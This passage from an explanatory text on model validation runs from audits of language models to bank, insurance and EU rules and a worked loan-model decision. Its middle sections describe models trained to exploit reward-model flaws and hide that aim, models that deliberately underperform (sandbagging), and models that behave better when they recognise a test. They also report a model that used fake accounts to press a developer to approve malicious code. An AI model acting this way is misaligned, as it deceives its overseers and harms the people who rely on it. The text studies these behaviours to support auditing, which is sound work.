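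The averages also hid large differences between personas. In one condition that passed, the eight personas with mostly cooperative traits cooperated 69% of the time and the other eight 18%, for an average of 43%.

A pair of prompts without a persona revealed a much more obvious problem. Nakajima rephrased and moved the sentence about the chance of another round without changing its meaning, and cooperation in the first round rose from 0 of 40 choices to 37 of 40. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of wording and position, but neither should have affected the choices.

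The study used one main model and only six games per persona in each condition, which is partly why the intervals are so wide. One of Nakajima's rules, written in advance, counted a prediction as successful if any persona, with either wording, responded clearly to the chance of another round. One did, with cooperation rising from 33% to 75%. However, any of 32 combinations could have met the rule, and the threshold was not adjusted for that number. After outside reviewers pointed this out, Nakajima stopped treating the result as a finding. A prediction written in advance should therefore name the case it concerns, or set a stricter threshold when many cases could satisfy it.

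### Whether explanations help people predict the next answer

A language model can also explain its answers in words, and the explanation may sound sensible even if it doesn't reflect how the model decides. Tests of counterfactual simulatability check whether it does. A reader sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a changed question. If the explanation is useful, readers who see it should predict better than readers who don't.

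Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured the improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The researchers turned records from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease and income, into short descriptions, and paired each with another record that differed in at most two details. They tested 18 models on 7,000 such pairs, with five other language models as the readers. Explanations helped for every model, reducing the readers' errors by 11% to 37%. A 30% reduction, for example, would raise the readers' accuracy from 70% to 79%. A model's own explanations helped more than those other models wrote for the same answer.

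However, for 6% to 15% of the pairs in the ten models with published rates, all five readers predicted wrongly after seeing the explanation. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The swap revealed that the victims' sex had decided the answer, which the explanation had concealed.

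Human readers seem to benefit less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to changed versions of yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

Language models that did the same task improved by 15 to 30 percentage points on average and agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time, so they are poor substitutes for people in these tests.

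Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found another reason to distrust such substitutes. They tested how well language models predict the output of text classifiers, using cases that the classifier got right half of the time. A reader that always gave the correct answer would score 50%. On several datasets, language models scored above 70% without seeing any explanation or example, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes by solving the task themselves. Showing them explanations improved their scores only slightly.

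Replacing class names with labels such as "Class 1" was meant to prevent this, but then the best "explanation" was one that only revealed which name belonged to which label. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's mistakes in the test and adding a worthless explanation of this kind for comparison.

Tools that read a model's internal activity have not yet solved the problem. Karvonen and colleagues gave language models three such tools and asked the models to predict whether a given edit would change a given behaviour. None of the tools made the predictions more accurate than those based on the conversation alone.

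A validator who can run the model can test a changed prompt directly instead of predicting the answer. Explanations still help the validator choose which changes to try. If the model's explanation for declining a loan is the applicant's debts, the validator can remove the debts from the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

### Audits with planted flaws

Paired prompts test only the differences someone thought of. Researchers plant a flaw in a model to find out whether auditors can discover it when nobody has described it to them.

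The best-known experiment comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores their answers. The researchers trained a language model to seek high scores by exploiting the reward model's flaws. They first taught it that reward models have 52 particular flaws, all invented, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of them. It went on to exploit flaws that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. They also trained it not to reveal its objective.

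Four teams then had three days to look for anything concerning, without knowing what the researchers had done. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, analysed the model's internal activity and tried prompts designed to expose the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and did not find it. One team is too few to show that limited access caused the failure, but the result supports asking for more than chat access.

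Later audits have been harder. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. One group prepared five models for auditors to examine. Two deliberately did badly on certain tests, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors wrongly accused all three harmless models. A test of auditors therefore needs sound models as well as flawed ones, just as a test of a review panel needs sound curves.

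*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with a language model so that the audit could be repeated many times. It planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in four versions each, making 56 models. An audit succeeded if at least one of the auditor's ten guesses about the model was correct.

| Audit | Auditor | Access | Success |
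|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, 2025 | Three human teams | Weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams |
| | One human team | Prompts only | 0 of 1 |
| Taylor and colleagues | One human team, 160 hours | Prompts and internal activity | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| | Same team, 80 more hours | Could also train the models | 2 of 5 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Language model | Ordinary conversation | 35.5% of audits |
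| | Language model | Conversation and the best extra tool | 58.0% |

The success rates are not comparable across studies, and the last two are inflated because nine wrong guesses carried no penalty. Success rates also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest type of model and 22.2% of audits of the hardest. Nobody knows which type is most like a model with a flaw that arose by accident in ordinary training, so a high success rate on planted flaws doesn't show that an audit would find an accidental one.

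An auditor can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (November 2026), researchers planted flaws in models of medical risk and let GPT-6 Astra examine them only by submitting cases and reading the predictions. To guard against this problem, they made sure that flawed and sound models returned responses in exactly the same form, and that error messages revealed nothing about the added code. They also kept every request so that they could read any in which the auditor had tried to inspect the software instead of testing the model.

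### How release reviews use this evidence

American bank guidance excludes generative AI. The most detailed public reviews of language models come from the companies that develop them, which publish a system card describing their tests with each major model. The companies sometimes acknowledge gaps in this testing. Mayne and colleagues quote the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic stated that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

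Some companies now also publish a longer argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment (harmful aims or tendencies that the developers did not intend) that is both unknown and present in all situations. It supports this claim with four kinds of evidence:

- experience with earlier models
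- experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned
- an analysis of how the company trained the current models
- an alignment assessment, which tests the models' behaviour directly

These four reasons may not be independent. For example, experience with earlier models is reassuring only if someone would have noticed a problem in them, and noticing one depends partly on the same kinds of test.

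METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the risk could stop being low as soon as a more capable model appears, even if that model passes the same tests.

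The review had its own limits. METR based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. For an earlier review, in March, METR had received other materials as well as the unredacted report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report mostly presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places.

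### When a model recognises a test

A credit model gives the same prediction for the same application whether a customer or a validator submits it. A language model also responds only to the text it receives, but test prompts often differ from real ones. They may describe an implausibly convenient opportunity to misbehave, or a company that doesn't exist. If a model has learned to behave better when a prompt contains such signs of a test, good test results do not show that it will behave well in use.

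Models may behave differently when they recognize a test, which already makes some real results hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or awareness of the test. In its risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

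A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of real cases, recognises a share r of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. The expected failure rate in testing is then

(1 − r) × m

As with directional tests, if the model passes all 300 independent cases, its failure rate in testing is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If the model recognises none of the tests, m is also below about 1%. If it recognises 90% of them, m could be as high as 1%/0.1, or 10%. If it recognises them all, the result places no limit on m, and neither would more tests of the same kind.

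Validators can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real conversations, with the users' permission. They can also measure how recognising a test affects the model's behaviour by using paired prompts, for example with and without a sentence saying that the conversation is part of a safety test. If the model misbehaves less often with the sentence, its results on any test it recognises are probably too favourable. If the sentence makes no difference, the model may have recognised both versions as tests, or it may respond to other signs of a test that the validators did not vary.

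## Independent review and the decision to deploy

Developers can and should run most of the tests themselves, because faults are easier to fix early. But unlike a validator, they have reasons to accept a convenient explanation. They chose the inputs and the training data, they have usually seen the curves before anyone asks whether the curves look right, and a failed check delays their own project.

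### What a validator needs

The US Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) uses the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Whether a review meets this standard depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many smaller banks, later adopted the same guidance. Under FDIC (2024), validators generally should not have built the model, should not use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. Developers may do some of the validation if an independent person reviews their work and adds tests. The regulators treated separate reporting lines as helpful but judged independence mainly by what validators did. A bank could show that validators had influence by pointing to models it had changed because of their findings.

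Validators also need to understand the field in which the model will be used, not just the mathematics, as the asthma problem in the pneumonia study showed. They need explicit authority to challenge developers and to take their findings to someone senior. Without it, a validator who finds shortly before launch that the model has learned a dangerous relationship can only document the problem.

People who use a model are a weaker source of criticism because, as the FDIC points out, they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A sales team paid by the number of loans it makes will complain when the model declines good customers, but probably not when it approves bad ones.

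### What different kinds of access allow

A bank can give the validator everything if it built the model itself, but if it bought the model, it may only be able to submit cases and read the predictions, or it may receive only the vendor's documents.

| Question | Full access | Queries only | Vendor documents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the prediction move the right way for our applicants? | Test them | Test them | Unknown, unless the vendor tested similar people |
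| How bad is the worst violation? | A solver can sometimes find it, or prove that there is none | A search may find a bad one but cannot rule out a worse one | Unknown |
| Would retraining change the relationship? | Retrain and compare | Unknown, unless the vendor supplies several versions | Unknown, unless the vendor tried it |
| Did faulty records cause a mismatch? | Inspect the training data | Look for jumps at suspicious values, such as 999 | Ask the vendor |
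| Does the model use a forbidden input? | Read the list of inputs and trace where each came from | Change the input; a different prediction proves that the model uses it | Rely on the vendor's statement |
| What can we do about a fault? | Repair the data, retrain or edit | Limit the use, adjust the output or ask the vendor for a repair | Limit the use or refuse the model |

A validator who can only query the vendor's model can still compute individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves and sensitivity indices and run directional tests, and can learn a lot from them with a good list of expectations. But the vendor can change the model after the tests, so the validator can store the predictions for a few hundred fixed cases and resubmit them monthly. If any prediction differs, the vendor has probably changed the model and the old results may not apply. Even if none differs, predictions for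 other cases could have changed, so the contract should also require the vendor to announce new versions.

Documents are much weaker evidence, even when the vendor is honest. Suppose a vendor reports that an extra missed payment wrongly lowered the predicted risk for 100 of 10,000 test applicants, or 1%. If 500 of those applicants were self-employed and all 100 failures were among them, the failure rate for the self-employed is 20%. The vendor's 1% is correct for its test applicants, but a lender whose customers are 60% self-employed should expect a rate of about 12%.

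The owner of a model can also make summary plots misleading, so validators should choose their own data and tests.

### Bank guidance in the United States

On April 17, 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of effective challenge but gives banks more freedom in how they carry it out.

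| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before first use; if that is impossible, the bank documents why and adds other controls | Generally before first use; with an urgent business need, the bank may start early and limit or closely monitor the model |
| Reviewers | Generally not responsible for developing or using the model | Independent enough to stay objective; the rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
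| Evidence that the design is sound | Theory, published research, data and sensitivity analysis | Theory for some models; for others, interpretability measures or comparison with another model may be more practical |
| Serious faults | No use, or use only under very tight constraints; rejection if the bank cannot fix the fault | The bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model |
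| Repeat reviews | At least once a year | As often as the model's purpose, method and changes require |

Both versions require attention to "conceptual soundness", meaning the quality of the model's design and construction, which includes the relationships it has learned. The 2026 text adds the phrase "interpretability measures" without defining it, but response plots and importance scores would be natural examples. The regulators present such measures as one possible kind of evidence, so a bank can follow the guidance without using them.

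The 2011 text gave specific guidance on sensitivity analysis that the 2026 text does not include. Where appropriate, banks were to make small changes to inputs and check that the output stayed within an expected range. An unexpectedly large change in output could mean the model was unstable. Banks were also to try extreme values and to vary several inputs together to reveal unexpected interactions. Management needed a clear plan for acting on the results, for example by changing the model, relying on it less or limiting its use.

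Even the older passage is mainly about the size of a change. If a small increase in missed payments lowers the predicted risk slightly, the output may well stay within the expected range. A validator would need a written expectation that more missed payments raise the risk to recognise this as a fault.

Under the 2026 guidance, a bank should understand the design, development data and performance of a vendor's model, and either validate the model itself or have an outsider do it, even if it does not receive the code, data or method. Before the revision, FDIC material suggested that a bank's policy might require the vendor to supply test results and documented limitations, and require the bank to do its own sensitivity analysis and benchmarking.

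The guidance is not binding. The regulators state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), because these are new and changing quickly. A bank has to choose its own controls for them. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including these systems. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models.

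The exclusion means that the guidance can cover only part of a system. Suppose a language model reads an applicant's bank statements and estimates income, and a boosted tree model uses that estimate to predict default. The guidance covers the tree model but not the language model. A validator should test the two together, because an error in the estimated income changes the predicted risk even if the tree model predicts well from correct incomes.

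### Insurance regulators

State insurance regulators in the United States have come closer to asking for written expectations. Their association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), published *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), a white paper for state staff who review the models insurers use to price car and home insurance. It covers generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression.

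In one item, NAIC tells the reviewer to obtain "a rational explanation" of why an increase in each input should raise or lower the predicted quantity, such as the cost of claims. The insurer must offer more than a correlation, but NAIC considers proof of causation "neither practical nor expected". If the insurer has no rational explanation, NAIC suggests closer scrutiny. In a separate item, NAIC asks how each rating variable relates to the risk of loss and says the model's results should match the expected direction.

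NAIC also gives an example of a suspicious reversal. Insurers express the effect of a characteristic as a relativity, a number that multiplies the premium. Suppose claims justify a relativity of 0.7 for a characteristic considered alone, but the model gives 1.25 after accounting for the other inputs. Customers with that characteristic would pay 25% extra instead of getting a 30% discount. A change from 1.5 to 1.25 would be much less surprising. When the effect reverses, NAIC suggests asking whether the characteristic is negatively correlated with other causes of risk. For instance, sports cars might raise claims among drivers of any given age, yet have a good overall record because most of their owners are middle-aged.

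Another item asks for the inputs that the insurer tried and rejected. If an insurer tests 1,000 inputs that have no real effect, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one has a p-value of 0.001 or lower is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

so an impressive p-value means little until the reviewer knows how many inputs the insurer tried.

The main weakness of the request for a rational explanation is that NAIC does not ask insurers to write it before they see the model's results. The request is also at the third of four levels of importance, so reviewers need the explanation only when concerns remain after the first two. The review of a model with a wrong but inconspicuous relationship may never reach the third level, although the more general request about expected direction is at the second.

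The insurance trade association NAMIC objected for a different reason. It argued that the draft told regulators to demand that every rating factor be causal or intuitive, which no law required. It is reasonable to scrutinize a factor more closely when it lacks an explanation, but not to reject it automatically.

Regulators also need a way to test the model. NAIC suggests they obtain a calculator, such as a spreadsheet, that gives the premium for any customer, so they can change one characteristic at a time. For credit scores and telematics, which records how people drive, they may have the model's output but not its inputs. They can compare average scores between groups of customers, but they can't draw an ICE or partial dependence (PD) curve because they can't hold the other inputs fixed.

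NAIC later extended its lists to other models. *Appendix B-Trees* (NAIC, 2022) covers random forests and boosted trees, and *Non-GLM Model Documentation* (Kloese, Yu and Perez, 2024) also presents an appendix for generalized additive models (GAMs).

Many state insurance departments have no actuary, so NAIC staff review models for them on request. Under a draft manual for these reviews (NAIC, 2025), the staff do not recommend accepting or rejecting a model, and do not separately analyse whether its inputs are correlated with unlawful characteristics. The state regulator has to make that decision and do that analysis, which may be difficult for a department without an actuary, even with a good technical report.

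### European and medical device rules

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's credit. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, reports that the duties will now begin on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products.

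The duties include risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' news article *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*. Under Article 9 of the Act, developers must test a high-risk system against measures and thresholds set in advance, before they sell it or put it into use. A dated list of expectations with tolerances would fit this requirement well, but Article 9 does not specify which relationships to test. Developers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance, so the Act does not guarantee an independent validator.

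The US Food and Drug Administration regulates many medical prediction models as devices. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that makers describe a model's inputs and design, and report its performance on independent data and in different groups of patients. A maker could do all this without stating how any input should affect the prediction. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals is exempt from device regulation if they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves and it meets certain other conditions. That review is a weak substitute for testing, because reviewers often accept plausible explanations of faulty models.

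### Sensitivity auditing

A validator can confirm that a model meets every expectation and still miss that it was built to answer the wrong question. Andrea Saltelli and colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing in 2013 to examine the choices behind a model as well as its numbers. They designed it for models that inform public policy, where people with different interests may dispute both the evidence and the problem. The European Commission's guidelines for assessing new policies recommend sensitivity auditing when those affected disagree about the nature of the problem.

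It has seven rules. The questions in the table apply them to a loan model.

| Rule | Question for the lender |
|---|---|
| Use no more mathematics than the job needs | Would a scorecard with six inputs rank applicants about as well? |
| Look for hidden assumptions | Did the developers assume that people the lender rejected would have repaid like those it accepted? |
| Check whether anyone has exaggerated or understated the uncertainty | Did the developers train 24 versions and report only the best? |
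| Find the problems before critics do | Has anyone outside the project tried to make the model fail? |
| Be open about how the model works | Could a declined applicant or a consumer group understand and dispute the reasons? |
| Address the right problem | Does the lender need to know who will default, or who could repay a smaller loan? |
| Analyse uncertainty and sensitivity thoroughly | Did the analysis vary all the inputs and modelling choices together? |

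The pneumonia models failed the sixth rule because they did not predict the risk of death at home. A loan model can fail it too. Some applicants may default partly because the lender charged them a high interest rate. A model can predict these defaults accurately without showing that a lower rate would have prevented some of them.

Sensitivity auditing has no pass mark, and two careful auditors could reach different conclusions about the same model. It can also become a vague exercise in which everyone agrees that assumptions matter. To prevent this, the auditor can require a written answer to each question, with evidence and the name of the person responsible. The audit should ideally start before the developers collect any data, because if they learn only at the end that the model predicts the wrong outcome, they will have wasted the work in between.

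### The decision record

The person who decides whether to deploy the model needs the test results in one place, and so does anyone who later investigates a complaint. A good record has enough detail for someone who wasn't involved to repeat the tests.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact model | Version 3.2, with a code computed from the file that would change if anyone altered it |
| Purpose | Approving or declining personal loans of up to 15,000; not setting interest rates |
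| Expectations | The original list with its dates, grades, tolerances and authors, and any later changes |
| Access | The validator had the model file and training data, but not the method behind a purchased credit score |
| Results | Every test, including failures, with the number of cases and where they came from |
| Mismatches | The cause of each one, the evidence for it, and anything still unexplained |
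| Versions | Four tested; the first three failed |
| Gaps | No test of loans above 12,000 to people earning under 25,000, because the data contain only 30 |
| Decision | The validator's recommendation, the name of the person who decided, the reasons and any disagreement |
| Limits | Which applicants the model may not score, how the software enforces this, and when permission expires |
| New check | Required after retraining, a change of data supplier or an extension to new customers |

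The purpose entry matters because a model that is sound for one use can be harmful in another. If the lender later wants to use predicted risks to set interest rates, the validator has to recheck calibration.

A manager may overrule the validator, for example because the existing method is worse than the model. The record should then contain both views. If managers overrule the validator every time, the validator has no influence, whatever authority the organisation's policy gives them.

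### A worked decision

Suppose a lender has three candidate models for the same personal loans. It judges them against the expectations, tolerances and consequences it agreed in advance, which are listed in the loan table in the section on writing down expectations. The validator tests each model on 3,000 recent applicants. These are the invented results that affect the decision; all three models meet the remaining expectations.

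| | Limit | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants for whom a further missed payment lowers the risk by more than 0.2 points | 2% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Predictions outside the plausible range | 1 in 1,000 | None | None | None |
| Inputs that contain marital status or a title | None | None | None | One |
| AUC | No limit | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Decision | | Deploy | Deploy with limits | Do not deploy |

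Model A failed the missed-payment test for 18 applicants. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 0.9% for the failure rate, safely below the limit. The validator still examines the 18 cases and finds that the largest fall is 0.6 points, with no obvious pattern. The lender approves the model for deployment for one year, for this type of loan only.

The decision for Model B is to deploy it with limits. The test failed for 75 applicants, so the lender cannot deploy the model until the validator finds the cause. Of the 240 self-employed applicants, 66 (27.5%) failed, accounting for most of the 75 failures. The training data contained few self-employed borrowers, and when the developers retrained the model with other random seeds, the reversals occurred for different self-employed applicants. The data evidently do not determine the relationship for this group.

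The lender considers using the model only for applicants who are not self-employed. The failure rate among the 2,760 already tested was 0.3%, but the validator chose this group after seeing the results, and so draws a new sample of 3,000. The test fails for 12 of them, or 0.4%, with an interval of about 0.2% to 0.7%. The validator also repeats the other tests on the new sample, and the model passes.

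Under this limit, if the lender receives 200,000 applications a year and 8% come from self-employed people, staff will have to decide 16,000 by hand. At half an hour each, that is 8,000 hours of work, and staff will make mistakes just as the model does. The lender also needs its lawyers to confirm that it may handle these applications differently. If they agree, the lender should configure the software not to score self-employed applicants, because busy staff can easily ignore an instruction in a manual.

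The lender should not deploy **Model C**, although it has the highest AUC and the fewest missed-payment failures. The validator traces an input called "household code" to its source and finds that a supplier builds it partly from titles such as "Mrs". The lender had agreed to reject any model with such an input, whatever its other results. A validator who had only the vendor's documents might have assumed that "household code" described the address.

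If the developers remove the code and retrain the model, the validator has to repeat the whole check. The validator should also compare predictions for married and single applicants, if the lender may lawfully hold data on marital status. Until a model passes, the lender continues with its existing method and should run the same tests on it.
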